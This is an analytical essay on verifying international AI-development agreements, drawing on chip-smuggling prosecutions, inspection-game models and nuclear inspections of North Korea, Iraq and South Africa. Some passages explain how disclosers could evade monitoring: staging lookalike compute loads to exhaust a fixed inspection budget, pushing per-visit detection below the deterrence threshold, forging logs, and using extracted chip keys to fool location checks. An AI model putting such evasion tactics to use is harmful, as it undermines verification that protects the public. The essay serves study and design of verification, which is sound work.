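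Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If 1% of genuine servers fail to start because they are broken, an honest discloser has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 60 tests. The inspector therefore needs a slower second test for the machines that fail, such as opening the case to see whether the chips are there.

### Relabelled chips and a rented room

Prosecutors allege that stickers made fakes look genuine in the Super Micro case, while false labels made restricted Nvidia chips look like an unknown brand in a Houston case. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reported that prosecutors in the Houston case charged Fanyue Gong with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers do this in a New Jersey warehouse, and the next day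 agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan with helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling in a related case, as did Hsu's company, Hao Global. Hsu had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia chips, and shipped chips abroad under false papers, one of which described them as "Computer Servers". Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. In February 2025, while the scheme was running, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

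In a Taiwanese case, the alleged decoy was space that a small technology company said it had rented from a data-centre operator. The company wanted to buy 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and declared that it would install them there. Staff from Super Micro and Nvidia visited the space on 10 September 2025. UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪* reports that prosecutors allege the buyer was passing off a price quotation as a lease, and that the space was too small for 130 servers. They also allege that an Nvidia manager knew both facts and concealed them from colleagues checking the site. Nvidia told Bloomberg it had found no sign that its employees knew of the diversion. The data-centre operator's project manager also denies any crime, and compares the operator's role to that of a landlord.

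The visit took place before the buyer had the servers, so it could at most test whether the buyer's plan was feasible. Comparing the room's capacity with the size of the order would have been a strong test, since falsifying a lease doesn't add floor space or electricity. By early 2026, prosecutors allege, 74 of the 130 servers had gone to China. The other 56 were on their way to Japan when customs officials asked for an export permit. One of the accused applied for it with false information, which exposed the scheme.

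In all of these cases where the discovery is publicly explained, the fraud was exposed by evidence from outside the objects and papers that the accused had prepared for inspectors, not by a count of machines. An undercover agent saw the relabelling, and an application to a government office revealed the Taiwanese shipments. Tracking chips from factory to data centre also relies on evidence from outside what the discloser prepares.

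These cases are a biased sample, because a decoy that fooled everyone would never lead to a prosecution. They show some of the ways decoys fail but do not give a detection rate. Exposure also may not lead to punishment. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions over Nvidia equipment, and in one of the five a court excluded key evidence.

### Deception that leaks evidence

Making a decoy can produce evidence even if the finished decoy is perfect. Someone has to order the replicas, rent the warehouse, move the stickers and write the false papers. Suppose a scheme has 20 such steps, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The scheme then has a 64% chance of being exposed, by the same formula used for sampling servers. With 100 steps, the chance is over 99%. An elaborate decoy is therefore riskier than leaving something out of a declaration, which may require only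 a few people to keep quiet.

In 2019, Jeffrey Pawlick, Edward Colbert and Quanyan Zhu published a general model of such "leaky" deception. It builds on signalling games, in which a sender with private information chooses a message and a receiver decides how to respond. In the usual version, a lie looks exactly like the truth. Their model adds a detector that sometimes warns the receiver when the sender lies and, less often, when the sender is honest. They had computer security in mind, where defenders set up fake machines to lure intruders, and some intruders can tell the machines are fake.

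Suppose 20% of disclosers are cheating, and every discloser claims to have all its servers. Leaked evidence leads to warnings about 60% of the cheats, and malicious or mistaken tips lead to warnings about 10% of the honest disclosers. A warning has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the probability of cheating from 20% to 60%. Without a warning, the probability falls to 10%. An observer who investigates whenever cheating is more likely than not will investigate 60% of the cheats, even if none of its inspectors can recognise a decoy.

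Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu also found that deceptive senders can benefit from an accurate detector when observers start out very suspicious. If 60% of disclosers cheat and no evidence leaks, an observer who accepts only claims that are probably true will reject them all, and cheating gains nothing. If a detector then flags 80% of cheats and 10% of honest disclosers, only a quarter of the unflagged claims are false. The observer starts to accept those claims, so one cheat in five gets through. The observer is still better off, because it now also accepts 90% of the honest disclosers.

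In one model, detectors that catch a large share of lies encourage more honesty than detectors that rarely accuse the innocent. This suggests that an observer collecting tips should accept a fair number of false ones to miss fewer real ones, as long as it can easily check tips before acting on them. If every tip led straight to sanctions, honest disclosers would have good reason not to take part.

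### How likely detection must be to deter cheating

An observer can also succeed by making cheating unattractive from the start. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the mathematics of this problem in 2002, under the name of inspection games. In the basic game, a discloser that complies gains nothing and loses nothing. One that cheats gains b if it escapes detection and loses p if the observer catches it. If the chance of being caught is c, cheating is worth

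(1 − c) × b − c × p

on average. This is negative, and a discloser that cares only about the average will comply, when

c > b / (b + p)

If the penalty equals the gain, the observer must catch more than half of all cheats. The threshold falls to 25% if the penalty is three times the gain, and to 5% if it is 19 times the gain.

The chance of being caught is the chance that an inspection takes place multiplied by the chance that it exposes the cheating. If the penalty is three times the gain and 5% of the servers in the warehouse are fake, an inspector who runs 60 perfect tests per visit needs to visit a little over a quarter of the time to deter cheating. If better replicas reduce each test's success rate to 10%, the inspector has to visit a little over 96% of the time. If they reduce it to 5%, each visit has only a 14% chance of catching the cheating, and cheating pays even when the inspector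 comes every time. An imperfect decoy can therefore defeat deterrence if it pushes the chance of detection per visit below b / (b + p), where b is the gain from cheating and p is the penalty.

Inspections also cost the observer money. If the threat of inspection deterred everyone, the observer could save that money by not inspecting, and then the discloser would gain by cheating again. When neither side can commit to a strategy, in equilibrium the discloser sometimes cheats and the observer sometimes inspects. Suppose a visit costs 1 and catching a cheat is worth 20 to the observer. With perfect tests, the discloser cheats about 5% of the time, which is just often enough to make a visit worth its cost. With tests that succeed 10% of the time, it cheats about 19% of the time.

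Heavier penalties do not change those cheating rates, because the rates depend only on the inspector's costs and benefits. They only let the inspector inspect less often. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir describe how the inspector can deter cheating by announcing a rate of random inspections just above the threshold and committing to it. The discloser's best response is then to comply, but the inspector must keep paying for inspections that it expects will find nothing.

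The people who face the penalty may not be the ones who gain the most. Liaw, Chang and Sun each faced up to 20 years in prison on the export-control charge alone, but the customers in China who allegedly received the servers are not defendants. Those customers risk little more than losing a shipment, so deterring them would take a much higher detection rate than deterring a broker in California. When the discloser is a state, the penalty p is mainly what it would lose if the agreement collapsed, as in Coe and Vaynman's condition for arms control.

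### Decoys that waste inspections

The replicas in the Super Micro case faked compliance by standing in for servers that should have been in the warehouse. A discloser could also fake violations, staging suspicious but harmless activity so that inspectors spend their time in the wrong places.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) study whether a power meter outside an operator's control can reveal training in a data centre that has declared only inference. Their method looks for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training usually produces, and it would also flag other work with the same rhythm. They dismiss the tactic of staging this rhythm without training anything, and leave it out of their analysis, because faking evidence of the activity an operator wants to hide "buys a concealing operator nothing".

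This argument is convincing for a single data centre. An operator that is secretly training gains nothing by adding a second load that sets off the same alarm. But the argument assumes the observer can follow up every alarm, and an observer watching a whole country may not be able to.

Suppose 100 sites have set off alarms, one of them hides a banned training run, and the observer can visit 10. If a visit always reveals the truth and the observer chooses at random, the chance of finding the banned run is 10%. If the discloser adds 100 harmless lookalike sites that set off the same alarm, the chance falls to 5%, because the observer can still visit only 10. If five of the original 100 sites hide banned runs, adding the lookalikes cuts the chance of finding at least one from 42% to 23%.

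In the inspection game, a penalty of 12 times the gain has a threshold of about 7.7%. That penalty would deter the single banned run before the discloser added the lookalikes, but not afterwards. The jump in alarms would make the observer more suspicious of the discloser but would not help the observer find the right site. Kimpson and colleagues' claim therefore holds for one monitored facility but fails for a large group of facilities with a fixed number of visits.

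Cost limits the use of decoys, because each one has to draw real power through real hardware, and staging 100 could cost more than the hidden run is worth. Decoys become much cheaper if the discloser already has legitimate work with a similar pattern of activity, such as permitted training runs, and only has to schedule it at the right sites.

The observer can respond by running a cheap second test on the alarms before it sends anyone. If the test cleared 90 of the 100 lookalikes and none of the original suspects, 110 sites would remain, and the chance of finding the banned run would recover to 9.1%. But if the test wrongly cleared the site with the banned run, the observer would never visit it.

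An agreement could also make staging a lookalike a violation. Ten random visits among the 200 sites would then have a 99.9% chance of reaching the banned run or a lookalike, so staging lookalikes would make the violator much more likely to be caught. But inspectors would have to prove that a harmless load was there to mislead them, which is hard if it is also doing useful work.

Letting the number of visits grow with the number of alarms may be simpler. If the observer has the right to visit a tenth of all flagged sites, the 100 lookalikes bring 10 more visits, and the chance of finding the banned run stays at 10%. Inspectors don't have to prove motive under this rule, and a discloser that adds lookalikes only brings more inspectors into its own buildings. But the observer must be able to afford the extra visits, because a discloser that knows the inspection budget is fixed can still exhaust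 it.

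## How weapons inspectors tested states' declarations

A false declaration about a whole weapons programme has to agree with everything the programme left behind, whereas a decoy only has to fool an inspector at one place and time. In consistency checking, inspectors work out which physical traces a declaration implies, then measure them. If a state declares only half the plutonium it has made, it must also understate how much fuel it took out of its reactor, how long the fuel had been inside, and how much waste remained, because these figures are physically linked. But it can't easily alter waste that is already in a tank.

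North Korea, Iraq and South Africa each gave inspectors a declaration in 1991 or 1992 that left out something important. Inspectors discovered North Korea's omission through measurements and Iraq's through purchase records and a defection, while South Africa admitted its own.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, used to check mostly whether states' declarations were accurate. In Iraq, its inspectors could visit only four locations at the Tuwaitha research centre, which had hundreds of buildings and was where every part of the country's secret nuclear weapons programme had begun. Former IAEA officials recall how cases like this one pushed the agency to also check whether declarations were complete, in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory.

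### North Korea: plutonium that did not match its waste

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. The country said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes three ways the samples contradicted the declaration.

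The wipes from the glove boxes gave dates. Plutonium-241, one of several forms (isotopes) of plutonium in used fuel, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, so each batch starts with almost none. After t years,

americium-241 / remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14) − 1

which is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single operation in 1990 should have left one ratio, a little above 10% by mid-1992. The IAEA's results instead pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

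The plutonium also did not match the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 becomes, and chemical separation does not change that share. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore have the same share, but North Korea's samples did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves that don't fit. The fuel had also been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had made more plutonium.

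North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

Within about two months, the samples showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much. The missing plutonium might have been a few tens of grams from a small research reactor, or several kilograms from the main one. Testing the waste could have settled the question, and satellite photographs showed two likely waste sites that North Korea had camouflaged shortly before inspections began. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building. Earlier photographs showed two storeys, but someone had since piled earth against the lower one.

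North Korea refused to let inspectors examine the basement or visit the second site, saying both were military. On 1 April 1993, almost 11 months after the declaration, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the formal grounds were the refusal of access, and the agency still could not say whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to "grams or kilograms".

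North Korea then destroyed much of the remaining evidence. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the main reactor, to learn whether they had been there since 1986. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor much faster than it had said it would, without letting inspectors choose rods. It later offered samples from the storage pond, but by then no one could tell where in the reactor each rod had been. Albright estimated that North Korea might have 6 to 13 kilograms of separated plutonium, enough for one or two weapons, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to underestimate.

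Measurements settled this case, with help from intelligence agencies' satellite photographs. But the former officials interviewed by PNNL say that North Korea allowed the wipes voluntarily, two years before any state had to accept them, because it did not know how much they could reveal. A state that did know could clean its glove boxes or refuse the wipes, so a new measurement will probably detect cheating less often later than its first success suggests.

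### Iraq: 39 tonnes of food for bacteria

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to make a "full, final and complete disclosure" of those programmes. The IAEA handled the nuclear part and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Their inspectors could go anywhere at any time, see any document and ask to interview anyone. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a one-page denial that it had a nuclear programme.

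Iraq declared a small military biological research project whose 10 staff had produced 10 papers. UNSCOM checked this against Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. The United Nations (1995) reported in April that Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988, supposedly for hospital tests, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The shipment would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally receive packages of 1 kg or less because opened media spoils quickly.

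Iraq had to keep changing its explanation for its imports of bacterial growth media as UNSCOM asked new questions. It called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990. About 17 tonnes were missing, and Iraq claimed that it had sent them to hospitals where rioters destroyed both the media and the paperwork. This account implied that none of the missing media had gone to regions without riots. Iraq also hadn't tried to resupply the affected hospitals, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition. It produced documents to prove the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

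None of this evidence directly proved that Iraq had a weapon. UNSCOM concluded only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the missing growth media to produce biological agents. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced them as part of an offensive programme, but denied ever putting them into weapons. The missing media had put pressure on Iraq, but so had sanctions. Iraq had told UNSCOM that it would discuss biological issues only if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good.

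On 4 August 1995, Iraq submitted another "full, final and complete" disclosure, again denying that it had filled weapons with biological agents. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run many of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. By 17 August Iraq had withdrawn the disclosure and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It then directed inspectors to a chicken house on Kamel's farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes these events.

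The purchase records therefore helped inspectors get Iraq's first admission about five weeks before the defection usually credited with exposing the programme. But it took that defection to get Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves, more than four years after inspections began, even though UNSCOM had far stronger rights than inspectors usually get.

When Iraq corrected one declaration, others no longer matched it. Iraq had previously listed the newly admitted biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones, so UNSCOM had to redo its chemical accounts too. Iraq had also declared that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when the true figure was 83. Overstating the number by six helped Iraq hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

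The missile figures were hard to check because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in summer 1991 without inspectors present, in violation of the Security Council's resolution. This left gaps in the accounts that Iraq could no longer fill, even by being honest. The United Nations (1999) stated that UNSCOM could not verify that Iraq's biological declaration was complete, or even draw up a balance of what Iraq had made and destroyed.

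The same gaps became evidence against Iraq before the 2003 war. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate review, quotes an American intelligence estimate that relied on UNSCOM's unfinished accounts and its view that Iraq could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, started from the lists of unresolved questions. In December Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. The American government rejected the declaration, but after the invasion its search teams found no stockpiles.

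A gap in the accounts is weak evidence of hidden weapons if the state may have destroyed them without keeping records. Suppose inspectors would find such a gap 90% of the time if Iraq still had weapons and 80% of the time if it had secretly destroyed them. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so an observer who thought it 50% likely that Iraq still had weapons should raise that only to 53% after learning of the gap. Iraq's record of lying justified a high starting probability, but the gap should have raised it only slightly.

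In 1997 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had a "coherent picture" of Iraq's nuclear programme and that chasing every remaining detail was bringing diminishing returns. One of its former inspectors told PNNL that no declaration can be full, final and complete, because nobody knows every detail. The IAEA's standard was more realistic than demanding a perfect account, but a coherent picture can still leave out something large, as the agency had found in South Africa.

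### South Africa: a confession that inspectors could check

South Africa declared its nuclear material on 30 October 1991, after joining the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its declaration included highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a research reactor or a bomb, but did not mention that the country had built bombs. Inspectors visited every site they asked to see. At one, in the Kalahari desert, they found a metal building on a concrete floor, took samples, and saw no sign of nuclear testing. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) concluded that the team had "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete.

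On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. It had also dug two shafts for underground tests at a site in the Kalahari, but abandoned them unused in 1977. The IAEA's inspectors had correctly found that no nuclear material was missing, but they had missed the weapons programme that produced it. One inspector later said that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself if South Africa had not disclosed the programme, because there was too much highly enriched uranium for the research reactor alone, but the 1992 report contains no such suspicion.

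South Africa had also destroyed evidence. It finished shredding most of the programme's classified documents on 23 March, the day before the announcement. Inspectors still came to accept its account, mainly because they could estimate how much bomb material it could have made.

Enrichment divides natural uranium into a small product rich in uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a large amount of depleted waste. Inspectors usually check whether the uranium-235 that entered the plant equals the amount in the product plus the amount in the waste. In 1992 the amounts did not match, because the operators had seen the waste as nearly worthless and had not measured it carefully. In a plant with 300 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste's estimated uranium-235 content amounts to 30 kg, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

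Inspectors therefore reconstructed 15 years of the plant's operation from its daily records of shutdowns, equipment and electricity use. IAEA rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but it had kept many since the 1970s. Rich Hooper, who led this work, told PNNL that he calculated how much the plant could have produced before he knew how much South Africa had declared. Knowing the declared amount could have influenced his choices about uncertain losses. Forensic laboratories in several countries dated samples of the ink and paper, and their results agreed with the dates on the records. South African scientists explained chemical losses peculiar to their process, and Hooper said the work would have had no chance of success without their explanations.

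The amount of enriched uranium the plant could have made matched the amount South Africa declared. Inspectors also traced the uranium from the weapons makers back to storage, and compared the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks for each device. South Africa let them visit any place and speak to anyone they asked for. By September 1993, inspectors had completed 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, and the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the evidence was consistent with the declared programme. Less than six months had passed since the announcement, but inspectors had begun work on the uranium in 1991.

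The South African government itself revealed the weapons, and records and measurements made its account believable, but some questions remained open. South Africa had kept no records of the ordinary uranium used in its experimental devices, and Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that work on its low-enriched uranium continued after the 1993 report.

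### Why one contradiction counts for more than many matches

One contradiction is enough to refute a declaration. North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium in a single operation, so if it had done so in three different years, the claim was false, however many other details were correct. Successful checks cannot prove that a declaration is complete, because evidence of a missing item may be somewhere nobody looked. South Africa passed dozens of checks in 1992 even though its declaration omitted six bombs.

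Inspectors who find a contradiction still have to rule out innocent explanations. In 1992 they found discrepancies in both North Korea and South Africa. They resolved most of South Africa's by examining thousands of records and talking to the people who wrote them. North Korea's remained, and the country blocked the visits that might have resolved them. If inspectors had treated the first discrepancy as proof of cheating, they would have wrongly accused South Africa of hiding bomb material.

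The best evidence that South Africa had no hidden uranium was Hooper's estimate of the most its plant could have made. If a state can't have made much more than it declared, inspectors need not search the whole country for hidden material. But the estimate covered only the plants inspectors knew about, so it would have been no guide to the total if South Africa had a second, secret enrichment plant.

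### What carries over to AI

Inspectors could set a similar ceiling on undeclared computation by working out the most that a developer's chips could have done and subtracting the declared work. Chips suit this approach because they have serial numbers and sales records. In Iraq, the IAEA recorded the serial numbers of equipment it found and asked the manufacturers what else they had sold there. If it had found one machine and the manufacturer had sold five, it asked Iraq for the other four. The same comparison would help inspectors account for AI chips.

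However, even a perfect count of chips leaves total computation highly uncertain. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If inspectors know only that the chips averaged between 35% and 45% of top speed over a year, the total could be from 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range wide enough to hide three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. As with South Africa's uranium waste, a small error in a large total can hide the violation, so inspectors would need detailed operating records to narrow the range.

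The analogy with AI is weakest for those records. Inspectors could tell from the plutonium in North Korea's glove boxes when workers had purified it, even years later. A chip that has finished a banned training run keeps no comparable trace, and the discloser can copy the resulting model elsewhere and delete the original. Computer logs have no ink that inspectors can date, and a program can produce a false set far faster than a forger could fill 15 years of handwritten ledgers.

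Supporters of the analogy between nuclear and AI verification can reply that nuclear inspectors never relied on residue alone. Purchase records undermined Iraq's account of its biological programme, and operating records did the most to support South Africa's account of its nuclear programme. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and argues that the agency's strength lies in comparing what states report, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources. None of the three examples Krawec discusses in detail requires measuring radioactivity.

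Krawec rates a public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating and full hardware inventories a low one, because no international body has the power to demand the inventories. A ceiling on computation depends on those inventories. The public database could expose contradictions, but it would reveal little about a company that published nothing and bought its chips through intermediaries.

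Interviews are easier to apply to AI. Experts on the IAEA's team in Iraq struggled to understand a centrifuge design until Iraq, after two years, produced the engineer who knew it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. Engineers who run large training jobs would know similar details, and a false account would have to hold up when inspectors questioned several of them separately. But Iraq also sent spokesmen briefed with the official story, and a company or state could do the same.

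An agreement could also require developers to create the missing residue. During a run, they could deposit sealed digital fingerprints of their logs and of the partly trained model, which would expose any later changes to either. Inspectors could then test samples by recomputing them. A developer could still leave a whole run out of the records, so inspectors would also need the ceiling. And the deposits would have to begin before the run that inspectors wanted to check. By contrast, when inspectors arrived in North Korea in 1992, glove boxes there still held evidence from 1989 that nobody had meant to preserve.

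## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

An upper limit on undeclared computation is only as reliable as the chip inventory behind it. An observer can build that inventory by counting chips as they leave the factory and identifying any that are later unaccounted for. The observer can also search for the buildings, power supplies and staff that a large cluster needs.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking the chips, because secret data centres may be hard to spot, while very few companies can make AI chips. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost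 all of the most advanced processors in them. Probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of these chips. Inspectors could install cameras there and compare the number of parts at each stage of production, counting defective ones too. They would need the same access to China's smaller but growing chip industry.

### The chip balance

The calculation is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips broken or scrapped

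Suppose inspectors start from Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers have sold computing power equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide. The other figures here are invented, and each margin of error covers 95% of cases.

| Term | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.0 million | ± 0.4 million |
| Located | 18.8 million | ± 0.3 million |
| Broken or scrapped | 0.8 million | ± 0.2 million |
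| Unaccounted for | 0.4 million | ± 0.54 million |

If the three errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.54 million chips. The true number of missing chips could therefore be between zero and about 0.94 million. If a single mistake caused all three errors and they added up, the margin would be 0.9 million.

An inspector who accuses a party only when the gap exceeds 540,000 will accuse about 2.5% of honest parties. The next table shows the chance of detecting hidden clusters of different sizes, and how long each would take to do 10²⁶ FLOP of training at 40% of its top speed.

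| Hidden H100-equivalents | Detection rate | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 11% | 14 days |
| 500,000 | 44% | 6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 3 days |

To catch a cluster of 100,000 chips as reliably as one of a million, inspectors would have to make every error ten times smaller. Public estimates are not nearly that precise. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated its worldwide total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to its *Changelog*. A manufacturer's sales records would give a far more precise count of the chips made, so most of the remaining error would come from chips that buyers resold, stored or scrapped.

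Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Some may be in storage or at another site, and Epoch says it is possible that none reached China.

Customs records can also expose a gap, since the exporting and importing countries each record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Goods that pass through a third port can produce a similar mismatch, so the records are stronger grounds for investigating than for accusing anyone of smuggling.

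### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips are missing from any inventory that relies on honest buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, based on indictments and press investigations. To estimate the rest, Epoch assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a middle guess of 25% based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounting allegations that may be false, its median estimate was 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles gave a separate estimate of 700,000.

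Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total for China of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), but that includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated smuggling for 2024 alone, using a similar extrapolation from known cases.

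| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled its calculation of sales inside China on the CNAS method. Epoch's blended range may also be too narrow. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom in its first calculation and ten times in its second, but only five and a half times in the blend. Averaging narrows a range this much only if the errors in the two calculations are largely unrelated. But the servers that journalists saw on sale in China may include some of those in the Super Micro indictment, so a mistake about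 those servers could affect both calculations.

Nvidia calls smuggling insignificant, and a spokesperson put it at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. If they have found a quarter of it, as Epoch's middle guess implies, half a percent becomes 2%, close to Epoch's 3%.

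### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors could locate more chips if the chips reported their positions. In a ping check, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 km to the chip's possible distance. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km, so it cannot be in mainland China, about 2,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

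*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes how researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check. Only ping checks and physical inspections met their standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any of them.

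In a ping check, the chip identifies itself with a secret key stored inside it, so anyone who extracted the key could have another device reply from the approved location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia's tracking tool so far covers only a little over 100,000 of the tens of millions of chips that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced AI chips. It is not yet law, but congressional leaders agreed in early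 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A chip can therefore be where its owner declared it while training a model for someone the owner did not disclose.

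### Electricity, cooling and heat

A large cluster needs a lot of electricity wherever it is. With typical servers, networking and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 200 MW. Nvidia's newer B200 chips need a little over half as much electricity for the same computing power, so electricity use becomes a weaker sign of an undeclared cluster with each generation of chips.

Grid records can reveal a new load of hundreds of megawatts but not its purpose, since factories and ordinary cloud data centres also use that much. They also miss any power the operator generates itself. If the discloser is a state, it may control the records.

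Satellite images don't depend on the discloser's paperwork. Analysts at Epoch AI distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, implausibly high for the building.

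If a power estimate can be off by a factor of 1.4, a declared site could hide undeclared chips. If the estimate is 500 MW, the computers could be using 700 MW, and the extra 200 MW would power more than 100,000 undeclared H100s.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing power (range 30% to 79%). Epoch deliberately concentrates on large, recent sites and has better coverage of the United States, so this figure is not a detection rate. An intelligence agency could look harder, but Epoch finds many of its sites through company announcements, news and permits, which someone hiding a cluster would avoid. Epoch also acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 MW, and that standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement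 to their six main kinds of monitoring.

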